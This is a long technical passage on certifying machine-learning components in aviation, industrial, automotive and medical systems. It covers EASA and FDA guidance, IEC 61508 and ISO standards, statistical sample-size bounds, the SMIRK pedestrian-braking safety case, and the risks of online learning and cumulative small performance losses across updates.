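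Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that finds the runway during an approach and shows the pilot where it is. The company first describes the operational domain, the conditions under which the whole system is meant to work, such as daylight approaches with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. It then refines this into an operational design domain for the network and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The design domain includes conditions that matter only to the network, such as image brightness or blur from a vibrating camera, and it can be narrower than the operational domain. If the network needs 8 kilometres of visibility, the system must detect a drop to 6 kilometres and keep working without the network.

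According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA calls these domains a "proxy" for traceability in the 2026 draft of its next issue. Engineers can't trace a weight to a requirement, but they can check whether an image fell within the declared conditions. This check is weaker than traceability because the network can still give a wrong answer under conditions it was designed for.

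### Data that are complete, representative and independent

The developer divides the images into three sets. The training set determines the weights, and the developer uses the validation set to choose between candidate networks. (This machine-learning sense of "validation" is unrelated to the validation of requirements.) The developer keeps the test set out of training and uses it to measure how the network performs on unseen images.

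Engineers can check completeness by dividing the operational design domain into boxes and counting the images in each. Five conditions with ten ranges each make 100,000 boxes. They check representativeness by comparing the data statistically with the mix of conditions expected in service. The two aims can conflict. If one approach in 1,000 has snow on the runway, a representative set of 38,000 images will contain only about 38 with snow. The developer may need a second test set with many more snow images.

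EASA also requires that the test set share no data point with the training or validation set. Under that wording, a developer could still put one video frame in the training set and the next, almost identical frame in the test set. Keeping all the data from a given flight or airport in the same set is a better safeguard.

The agency prefers real test data but allows networks that imitate a more detailed computer model to be tested entirely on data from that model. Because that data could contain the model's errors, the agency also asks the developer to document the model's accuracy.

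### From the training computer to the aircraft

Before training, the developer specifies the type of network, the learning algorithm, the starting weights and the required performance. After training, engineers measure performance on the test set and check two kinds of stability. They retrain with different starting weights or slightly altered data to see whether training reliably produces a similar network. They also disturb the chosen network's inputs, for example with sensor noise, throughout its operational design domain. Further tests use images with snow or fog, images from outside the domain and images designed to fool the network. EASA considers formal methods promising for this work but, for now, limited to small regions around individual inputs.

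If the developer retrains the network because of its test results, the old test set may no longer count as unseen. Suppose the network misses runways at sunset, and the developer keeps changing the training until the network finds every sunset runway in the test set. A good score then shows only that the developer has fixed the network's errors on those images.

Engineers freeze the network during implementation by turning its weights into constants. They can also remove the software used only for training, leaving the installed network unable to learn. They also convert the network to a format the aircraft's computer can run, which may involve rounding.

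A small change in a network's score can change what the system does. For example, if the system displays a runway when the score is at least 0.5, and rounding reduces an image's score from 0.502 to 0.498, the runway disappears from the display. A test that permits differences of up to 0.005 would miss this change of 0.004, so engineers must compare decisions as well as scores. Under EASA's process, any conversion that alters the network's behaviour counts as part of training, and the developer must verify its effects at that stage.

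Engineers then repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted network, first on the aircraft's computer and then with the surrounding system and its sensors. Existing guidance covers many kinds of processor, but the agency says graphics processors, which often run large networks, need their own guidance. Finally, engineers check the verification itself, including whether their tests covered every requirement and the whole operational design domain.

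### Why active neurons are a poor measure of testing

Because code coverage reveals so little about a network, researchers have proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. It is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. But a single input can sometimes achieve full coverage, just as it can with code. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons:

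h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

y = h₁ − h₂

At x = 0, both neurons output 1, so with a threshold of zero, this one test achieves 100 percent neuron coverage. The output y is 0, so the test passes if the requirement is that y never exceed 1. But y equals 2x throughout the range, so the network violates the requirement whenever x is above 0.5, which is a quarter of all permitted inputs.

In a larger network, full coverage may take more than one input, but the measure has the same weakness. It records only whether each neuron was active at some point, not how the neurons' outputs combined. A developer could reach high coverage using only images taken in clear weather.

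EASA asks for coverage of the operating conditions, including every pair of parameters in the operational design domain. Eight parameters divided into five ranges each form 28 pairs with 25 combinations per pair, or 700 in total. Testing all eight together would involve 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet runway and a vibrating camera.

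### How many images are enough

The agency also asks for a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between the error rate measured during development and the error rate in service. The gap must be smaller than a chosen ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

One approach calculates the bound from the training data:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. If d is 13,000, about the number of weights in one ACAS Xu network, and δ is 0.001, a million training examples limit the gap only to about 26 percentage points. Limiting the gap to 1 percentage point would take about 1.6 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and says developers can instead calculate a bound from a large test set, without considering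 how complex the network is.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a bound of this second kind. The number of test samples is

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001,

n = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.01²) = 7.601 / 0.0002 ≈ 38,000

Suppose the runway network gets 380 of 38,000 test images wrong, an error rate of 1 percent. The developer can then claim with 99.9 percent confidence that the network's error rate in service is no more than 2 percent, because a test of this size would misestimate that rate by more than 1 percentage point at most once in 1,000 repetitions.

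Because the formula works for any error rate, it requires more images than necessary when errors are rare. If a network makes no errors on 688 independent images, that is enough to claim an error rate below 1 percent with the same confidence. Under Hoeffding's bound, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the number of images required to 380 million.

Even an error rate of 2 percent of images is far above the failure rates that aviation accepts. The designer could have the system display a runway only after five consecutive images agree. If errors were independent, five errors in a row would occur about three times in a billion. But haze that hides the runway in one image will probably hide it in the next, so the designer can't simply multiply the error rates in the safety assessment.

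### What the bound assumes

The samples have to be independent, but video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 38,000 frames in 21 minutes, possibly of one runway in one kind of weather. A safer choice is to treat each approach as one sample and record the share of its images that the network gets wrong. The bound still holds because this share lies between 0 and 1. But the developer then needs 38,000 approaches, which would take more than ten years at ten a day. Approaches to the same airport on the same morning are not fully independent either.

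The network also has to be final before anyone uses the test set. If its weights change afterwards, the 380 errors describe only the old network, and the new one could get any of the other images wrong. The developer can still use some of the old evidence by running both networks on new images, because the new network can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree. If they disagree on 0.5 percent of another 38,000 independent images, the true rate of disagreement is probably no more than 1.5 percent. The new network's error rate is then at most 3.5 percent, with 99.8 percent confidence. Nobody has to label the new images, but the comparison takes time and gives a looser limit. A network that learned continuously would change again before the comparison was finished.

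The last assumption is that the test images come from the same mix of conditions as the images in service. Suppose that 95 percent of test approaches were clear, with errors in 0.5 percent of images, and the other 5 percent were hazy, with errors in 10.5 percent. The average error rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%

If smoke from wildfires makes a quarter of approaches hazy, the average becomes

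0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 10.5% = 3%

The error rate has tripled and now exceeds the 2 percent limit, although no weight has changed. If haze was always part of the operational design domain, a monitor that checks each image against the domain will not raise an alarm. The operator can notice the change only by comparing the mix of conditions over many flights with the mix in the test set.

### What the documents say about online learning

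EASA has started to turn its concept paper into rules. In November 2025 it issued Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. The public had three months to comment. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular fields of aviation. *Christmas Challenge*, on the website 120magl, outlines the specifications' scope. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper.

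Industry is writing its own standard for developing these systems. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are preparing it together, and it will be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Their joint committee described the seventh draft in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

| Document | Scope on online learning | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Covers "offline learning processes where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval" | Published in March 2024; not binding |
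| NPA 2025-07 | Excludes "Online learning systems", in 120magl's summary | Proposal; the three-month consultation is over |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | No statement in the agency's announcement | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | "Non-adaptive ML in supervised mode", in Draft 7 | Unpublished draft; target date 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | Treats "learning AI" as a research topic | Published in 2024; the FAA plans periodic updates |

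Issue 02 is the most explicit in excluding "online learning processes". The applicant has to confirm that the system "presents no capability of online learning", and EASA says it will not accept applications involving online learning at this stage.

Proposed Issue 03 widens the range of techniques to include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from rewards. A developer can train it this way in a simulator and freeze it before release, so including the technique does not by itself allow online learning in flight.

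ED-324 has fallen behind schedule. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and that August the committee still aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with the next meeting on 7 December and publication targeted for 31 December. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

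Neither EASA's guidance nor the draft standard covers the most critical functions. EASA will at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only up to assurance level C, and those trained without labels only at level D. The draft standard also stops at level C for aircraft. For air traffic management, which has its own scale from 1 (most demanding) to 4, the draft allows software at level 2, whereas Issue 02 accepts only levels 3 and 4. A supplier could therefore follow the finished standard and still propose a system that EASA would not accept under Issue 02.

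### The American distinction

The FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI draws the same boundary as EASA's. The FAA avoided the terms "offline" and "online" because they might suggest an internet connection. EASA refuses applications of learning AI for now, while the FAA keeps them in a separate category as a subject for research.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require a system to perform its intended function safely without prescribing how engineers build it. Methods for showing that a learned system meets this requirement are still missing. The roadmap has no equivalent of the W-shaped process, and the FAA works out its expectations with individual companies in project-specific papers. Applicants in the United States therefore have a less detailed list of objectives to work from than those in Europe, and more to settle with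 the regulator case by case. The FAA wants to begin with low-risk uses. On a small drone, for example, it suggests that level D may be enough even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control.

### The case for freezing, and what it costs

Freezing a network after training ensures that the network used in flight is the one that was tested. Every aircraft in the fleet carries the same weights, so engineers who find a fault in the network on one aircraft know that the others have it too, and an accident investigator can reproduce an output from the recorded inputs. A faulty sensor may cause a wrong output, but the network cannot learn from the bad data and keep producing wrong outputs after the sensor is repaired. The FAA is concerned that AI that keeps learning after approval may learn something inaccurate, or something true only of one situation, and become less safe than it was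 when approved.

The case for freezing a runway detector is strong. Runways look much the same from one day to the next, so the network would gain little from learning during a flight, and a bad update could affect the next landing.

A frozen network cannot adapt when operating conditions drift. EASA recommends checking recorded data for drift, and the FAA would handle changes in the environment through the same in-service safety programme that covers conventional equipment. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect drift and degraded performance after deployment. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), which combines a review of standards with expert interviews, criticises practical guidance for the operating phase as still vague or dependent on processes led by developers and operators.

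An operator can detect an increase in haze fairly easily from recorded images. It is harder to notice that the correct output has changed, for example because airports have installed a new kind of runway lighting. The images may look ordinary, and nobody labels them in service, so the operator may not know that the network is making more mistakes.

Once the operator has found the drift, the company can narrow the operational design domain, for example by switching the system off in haze. This restores the old error rate but removes the system when the pilot may need it most. The company can instead retrain the network on new images and have the new version approved. EASA lists which evidence a developer can reuse after four kinds of change. After a move to a different computer, the developer can reuse the data and training evidence. A move to another airport is the closest of the four to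 drift. The developer can then keep the network's design and the data-quality requirements, but has to collect and label new data and repeat nearly everything from training onwards.

An airline fleet can gather the new evidence much faster than a test aircraft. A hundred aircraft each making four approaches a day would record 38,000 approaches in 95 days, although engineers would still have to label the images and check how independent the approaches were. According to mefby, the proposed Issue 03 would allow "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to collect data. The F-15 team did something similar in 2003, when it recorded the learning network's corrections without sending them to the control surfaces. While the fleet collected the data, its aircraft would still be flying with the old network or without one.

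A delay of months may be acceptable when a network must handle haze or new lighting, but not when an aircraft has just lost part of a wing. A frozen controller can help the crew then only if its developers included similar damage in the training data.

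## Functional safety standards for industry and cars

Aviation authorities can refuse applications for learning systems. Makers of industrial machinery and cars rely more on international standards. The general standard, IEC 61508, covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly, such as a circuit that stops a press when someone reaches in. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for cars.

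### Artificial intelligence at each integrity level

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A protective function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and less than once in 100 million hours at SIL 4. Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware that wears out. For software, the standard relies instead on good development practice, as aviation standards do. It lists techniques and grades each one for every SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended".

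The current edition, from 2010, lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of architecture techniques. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at SIL 2, 3 or 4. Developers may still use it at those higher levels if they justify it and the safety assessor agrees. The entry covers only AI that corrects faults in a running system, though people often assume it is broader. It dates from before deep networks were in common use.

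The next entry in the table, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grades and matters more for adaptive networks. ISO and IEC interpret the term in technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report treats a robot that changes its own weights through learning as reconfiguring itself dynamically, in contrast to regular updates, which go through a managed process. On this reading, IEC 61508 advises against online learning in safety functions from SIL 2 upwards.

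The reason is that the standard requires engineers to find design mistakes by review and test before release, and to leave the software unchanged afterwards. TR 5469 warns that continuous learning undermines this work, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Both entries are under review for the next edition.

### Research before and after 2018

Zhang and Li reviewed research on neural networks in control software against IEC 61508. They retrieved 950 papers, selected 83 published between 2011 and 2018, and checked them against nine properties that verification should establish under the standard. Most of the work concerned correctness, completeness, freedom from built-in faults, and fault tolerance. Few papers dealt with repeatability. None focused on precisely defined test configurations or on defence against common-cause failure, in which one cause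 defeats several protections at once.

Guidance has since begun to address these gaps. TR 5469 advises developers who use one network to monitor another to consider differences in the networks' training data as well as their algorithms. Zhang and Li also expected ISO 21448, then a draft for cars, to cover driving automation only up to level 2, but the edition published in 2022 applies to levels 1 to 5. The solvers described earlier have made proofs about small networks much faster, and the SMIRK project, discussed below, has published its code, data and tests so that others can repeat the tests. These individual advances do not show how far research as a whole has moved towards the neglected properties.

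### Three classes and six uses

TR 5469 sorts AI in two ways. The first is by how far existing safety methods apply:

- Class I: developers can use existing functional safety standards, for example because engineers can understand and check every parameter.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III: no known set of methods can do so.

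Components of one product can belong to different classes. The library that multiplies a network's weights may be in Class I, while the trained network is in Class II or III.

The second way is by what the AI does, which determines whether it may learn in service. The examples in the table are partly illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
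| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that triggers an emergency brake | No |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make decisions automatically | A network that diagnoses faults for a technician | No |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that sets a braking threshold | No |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases | No |
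| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often a safety system has to act | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A program confined so that it cannot affect safety | Possible |

The line between levels C and D is stricter than it looks, because a controller can make an accident more likely without changing the safety system. Suppose a conventional cut-out protects a chemical reactor from overheating and fails once in 1,000 demands. If the plant's controller lets the temperature reach the limit once a year, the reactor will overheat about once in 1,000 years. A controller that keeps learning might start to run the plant close to the limit, where output is highest, and reach the limit once a week. The reactor would then overheat about once in 19 years, even with the same cut-out.

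This controller belongs at level C, so the classification allows it to learn only during development. Its developer could move it to level D by limiting its behaviour so that it could not increase the demands on the cut-out. A conventional monitor and fallback are therefore not enough by themselves to make online learning acceptable under the classification. The F-15's learning controller would not qualify for level D either, because it could send commands to the control surfaces.

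TR 5469 presents the scheme as an example and sets no binding requirements. Its Class II is also hard to apply, because a developer has to decide whether the additional methods are sufficient. This is difficult partly because engineers usually design a separate protection for each hazard and test each one alone. A network does not allow this separation, since training images added to deal with one hazard can change its response to another.

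### The revision in late 2026

The third edition of IEC 61508 will adopt the three classes. Its draft scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies the standard's own requirements to Class I software. Class II software must also meet the requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III software, the draft states only that integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs it.

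Voting on Part 1 of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's notice for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), which still listed the part as in development. In May, IEC had registered the final text of Part 2, which covers hardware and whole systems. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the edition to be available in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

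TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. Comments on the committee draft of the examples part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. The new IEC 61508 could therefore appear before TS 22440, which it needs for most neural networks. Until TS 22440 is published, developers of Class II systems can use TR 5469 as advice but have no finished requirements to meet.

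### Three standards for one car

A car's pedestrian detector can fail because something in it breaks, or because it works as designed but the design is not good enough. ISO 26262 covers the first case, and ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality, covers the second. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI.

| Document | What it covers | Example | Work after release |
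|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of hardware and software | A memory fault corrupts a weight | Monitor for faults in the field; analyse the effect of each change and repeat the safety work it affects |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a malfunction | The network misses a child at dusk | Look for hazardous situations nobody had foreseen; reassess the risk and modify the function if necessary |
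| ISO/PAS 8800 | Both kinds of failure in AI, over its whole lifecycle | The training images included too few children at dusk | Collect field data and periodically re-evaluate the safety argument; retrain, revalidate, reapprove and redeploy |

Under ISO 21448, engineers first verify that the system handles the hazardous situations they know about. They then validate it by searching for hazardous situations they do not know about, and estimate how likely the system is to encounter one. They add any they find to the list of known situations. The process ends when the remaining risk is acceptable, but it can restart if engineers discover a new hazardous situation while the system is in service.

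ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds a model of how causes such as poor training data lead to wrong outputs. Developers use this model to derive requirements for the network and its data. The standard also applies to systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, because ISO 21448 covers only functions that depend on the car's awareness of its surroundings.

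ISO concedes that AI varies too much and changes too fast for it to set detailed requirements that would guarantee a low enough risk, so ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on helping each project build its own safety argument. This is reasonable, but it leaves each project to decide how much evidence is enough. The steps after release are also designed for a manufacturer that ships new versions, so a car that changed its own neural network's weights would do so without revalidation or reapproval.

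### From a hazard to a requirement for data

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) give a worked example of such an argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They published the complete safety case, code and 185 gigabytes of data for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS, York's later safety-case method, which has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument, and together they involve 34 documents and other items of evidence.

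SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than 4 seconds away, the system passes the camera image to a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters, which checks for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the system runs further checks, and then the car brakes as hard as it can. The operational design domain is deliberately easy, limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

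The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for something harmless, which can also be fatal and which the driver can do almost nothing to prevent. The first hazard leads to evidence in these steps:

1. The system must begin emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. The network must identify the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds.
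3. It must miss pedestrians in no more than 7 percent of images when they are within 50 metres.
4. The data must include every type of pedestrian found in the operational design domain.

For the fourth step, the team used the eight suitable figures in the simulator's catalogue: six adults in casual or office clothes, a boy and a male road worker. Each figure walked or ran through 616 scripted scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. The pedestrian images for training showed three of the adults, and those for the developers' own tests showed two others. The remaining woman, the boy and the road worker appeared only in the verification data. Engineers from a company not involved in training the network used this data for the final tests.

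This division made the final test harder because the network had never seen these three people. It also meant that the training data contained no children or road workers, although the full dataset included every type of pedestrian.

### The test results

A detection counts as correct only if the box that the network draws around the pedestrian and the true box share at least half the total area they cover. The final tests used 208,884 images. The table shows the results for the network alone and with a check for unfamiliar images, explained below.

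| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement; 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

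Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row casts doubt on this. The written requirement is that at most 1 percent of sequences may contain more than one miss, while the test report uses a limit of 3 percent. With the check switched on, SMIRK meets the 3 percent limit but not the 1 percent limit.

The team also ran the whole system in the simulator. They chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and direction, so that the scenarios covered every pair of conditions, and repeated these with small random changes. SMIRK began braking every time, and in the 25 original scenarios it did so at the first opportunity. It never braked in 13 further scenarios with cones, cubes and other shapes, or in their random variants.

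Two of the 25 scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which hit her at 58 km/h, almost its original speed. The scenario counted as a pass because the requirement was only to begin braking. Fifty successful runs also provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if the runs were independent and typical of real driving, a system that failed to brake in one of every 17 encounters would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 50.

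### The check that rejected the road worker

The network alone made too many false detections, mostly of shapes it misclassified as people. The team therefore added an out-of-distribution check, which rejects images unlike the training data. The check uses a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image to about a thirtieth of its size and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder was trained only on the training images, it should reconstruct similar images well and others badly.

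The check averages the squared differences between the original and the reconstruction, and rejects the image if the result exceeds 0.004. Suppose an image had only two pixels, with brightnesses of 0.5 and 0.7, and the autoencoder reconstructed them as 0.45 and 0.6. The error would be

(0.05² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.00625

so the check would reject it. At first the team checked whole images, but the road and sky swamped the differences between a person and a cone. The final version looks only at the area around the detected object. It is switched off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it proved unreliable.

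Within 80 metres, the check reduced false detections from 330 to 23 and rejected every shape. But this measure against the second hazard made the first one worse, because it also rejected some real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, the number of missed pedestrians rose from 165 to 2,927.

Of the 2,762 additional misses in the published counts, 2,546 were images of the road worker, 203 were of the boy and 13 were of the woman. This means SMIRK with the check missed the road worker in about 9 percent of images within 50 metres, which is above the 7 percent limit. The overall miss rate was 3.2 percent because SMIRK missed the other two pedestrians much less often. It probably missed the road worker more often because nobody in the training images wore work clothes.

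Borg and colleagues examine in detail the results for children, the group with the most errors overall, and show that they meet the limits. They do not do the same for the road worker, although they also require SMIRK to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. In the system tests, SMIRK braked in all four original scenarios with the road worker. However, once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, so one wrong rejection at the start could prevent braking altogether instead of delaying it by a tenth of a second.

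### What the argument covers

The safety case is an argument that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its assigned safety requirements within the operational design domain. One part covers the component's development and the other its deployment in the complete system. The argument is mainly about verification, because it explicitly assumes that the requirements are correct and relies on the earlier hazard analysis to justify this. The collision at 58 km/h is a matter of validation, since it shows that a system can meet its braking requirement and still hit a pedestrian at nearly full speed.

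The evidence applies only to the simulator, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated road contains only scripted objects, and little else changes apart from the clouds. A real camera would also capture animals, road signs and shadows, any of which the network might misclassify as a person. The team recorded the training and verification images with the car stationary. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and every other shape had a simple spherical one, which made the radar's task artificially easy.

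TR 5469 recommends that developers validate a simulator before relying on it, by comparing its sensors, vehicle and surroundings with real measurements. This matters because the SMIRK researchers had earlier found that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators. Simulation still lets developers try thousands of dangerous encounters without risk to anyone. But a manufacturer using the same argument for a real car would have to replace most of the evidence about data and deployment.

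Even a small fix would require the team to revisit much of the safety case. The obvious fix for the road worker is to train the check on images of people in work clothes. The check might then accept some of the shapes it now rejects, so the team would have to repeat the tests for both hazards. They would also need a new road worker for the final test, because the current one would no longer be unfamiliar. The catalogue has only one road worker among its eight figures, and the team has already used all eight.

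## Medical devices with updates approved in advance

A medical device maker in the United States that retrains a neural network may need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can release the retrained version. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application, stating which changes it may make later and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

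The FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave it a legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 515C covers plans for many kinds of device, not only those with AI. The details for AI are in non-binding guidance. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, August 2025), keeps the three-part plan of the December 2024 edition.

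| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for a hospital patient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the performance it must reach, and how and how often the manufacturer will install it | Retrain the network on more data to reduce false alarms |
| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance limits set in advance | Compare the new and original versions on unseen patients |
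| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the tests control the risks | Fewer false alarms could mean more missed emergencies |

The FDA recommends requesting advance approval for only a few specific changes and linking each one to the methods that will check it. Suitable changes include retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients the device already covers. The device must keep its intended use.

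### Automatic and local updates

In a manual update, a person reviews or decides something before the change takes effect. In an automatic update, software makes the change itself, possibly continuously as new data arrive. EASA refuses applications for online learning in aircraft. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but says little about what it would accept. It suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for these updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. In all six of the FDA's worked examples, the manufacturer makes and tests the change. An authorised plan is therefore "not blanket permission for autonomous learning", in the words of *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

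A guardrail is easy to test if it limits a single setting. Suppose a patient monitor gives each set of readings a score from 0 to 1 and sounds an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The plan could let the software move the threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 but not change the network's weights. Raising the threshold can only remove alarms, so the monitor misses the most emergencies at 0.8 and gives the most false alarms at 0.6. If the misses at 0.8 and the false alarms at 0.6 are both acceptable, so is every setting in between. Weights have no such order, so a manufacturer that wanted automatic retraining would have to prove a property for the whole permitted range of weights or test each new version before it took effect.

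The plan must also state whether an update will be global, with the same version on every device, or local, with versions adapted to particular hospitals or patients. For local updates, the plan should describe the conditions that justify a different version. In one of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of a program that recommends ventilator settings retrains the program for patients with a specific medical condition at certain sites.

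A hospital's local version may suit its patients better, but it needs its own evidence. If a test requires 1,000 emergencies and the hospital records 20 a month, collecting them will take more than four years, whereas fifty such hospitals sharing one version would need a month.

### Retraining a patient monitor

The FDA's first example is a program for intensive care units that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the network to give fewer false alarms. The plan allows this if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and a non-inferiority test shows that the new version's sensitivity, the share of real episodes the program detects, is no more than a set margin below the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the figures used here, a sensitivity of 90 percent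 and a margin of 2 percentage points, are invented.

The manufacturer first collects new data and keeps the test patients' records away from the developers. The FDA says test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. It also asks how the manufacturer will keep developers from learning too much about a test set they reuse.

Suppose the test set contains 1,000 episodes, each from a different patient. The original version detects 900 and the retrained version 895. They disagree on 55 episodes, of which the original alone detects 30 and the retrained version alone detects 25. The estimated change in sensitivity is

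(25 − 30) / 1,000 = −0.5 percentage points

and its standard error is about

√(25 + 30) / 1,000 = 0.74 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from −1.95 to +0.95 points. The retrained version passes because the lower end is within the 2-point margin. With the same proportions in only 400 episodes, the interval would extend down to −2.8 points, and the version would fail.

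If a version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release the update. It may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan. If the version passes both tests, the manufacturer documents the change, updates the labelling, tells users how performance has changed and releases it without another FDA submission.

The plan doesn't cover everything the retrained network may turn out to do. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer finds that a retrained version can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In the ventilator example, the plan allows the change, but the manufacturer has to determine the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol, which also requires a new submission.

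The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after release. In its guidance, it asks how they will track adverse events for each version, notice changes in groups of patients and respond to unexpected problems. It also asks whether they will have criteria or a plan for rolling back an update, "if applicable", so rollback is not a firm requirement. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* goes further and recommends stopping or rollback rules set in advance and, where appropriate, staged release.

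Rolling back a monitor is safer than returning a damaged aircraft to its conventional controller, because the previous version was working in the same hospital the day before. But somebody has to notice the problem before a rollback can happen. If sensitivity drops from 90 to 85 percent in a hospital with 20 episodes a month, expected misses rise only from two to three. Across 50 such hospitals they rise from 100 to 150, which is much easier to detect. The FDA's adverse-event database can't reveal this kind of decline, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, because gradual deterioration is not a reportable event.

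Fibresolve, an authorised device that helps to diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has already gone through an update of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the device's developers retrained the network under an authorised plan, keeping each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. The new version had to meet the same overall statistical limits as the original device and be non-inferior to the previous version for subgroups of patients. If later updates followed the same rules, the baseline for subgroups would change with each version, so results for a small group could decline step by step while the overall figures still passed.

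### How small losses add up

Suppose each update may lower the monitor's sensitivity by up to 2 percentage points from the previous version. Five updates could then reduce sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent, doubling the number of missed episodes from 100 to 200 in every 1,000, even though each update stayed within its margin. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it is compared with.

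Chance errors add to the problem. With the 95 percent interval used above, a version whose true loss is exactly 2 points still has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. If a manufacturer tests 20 such versions on independent data, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

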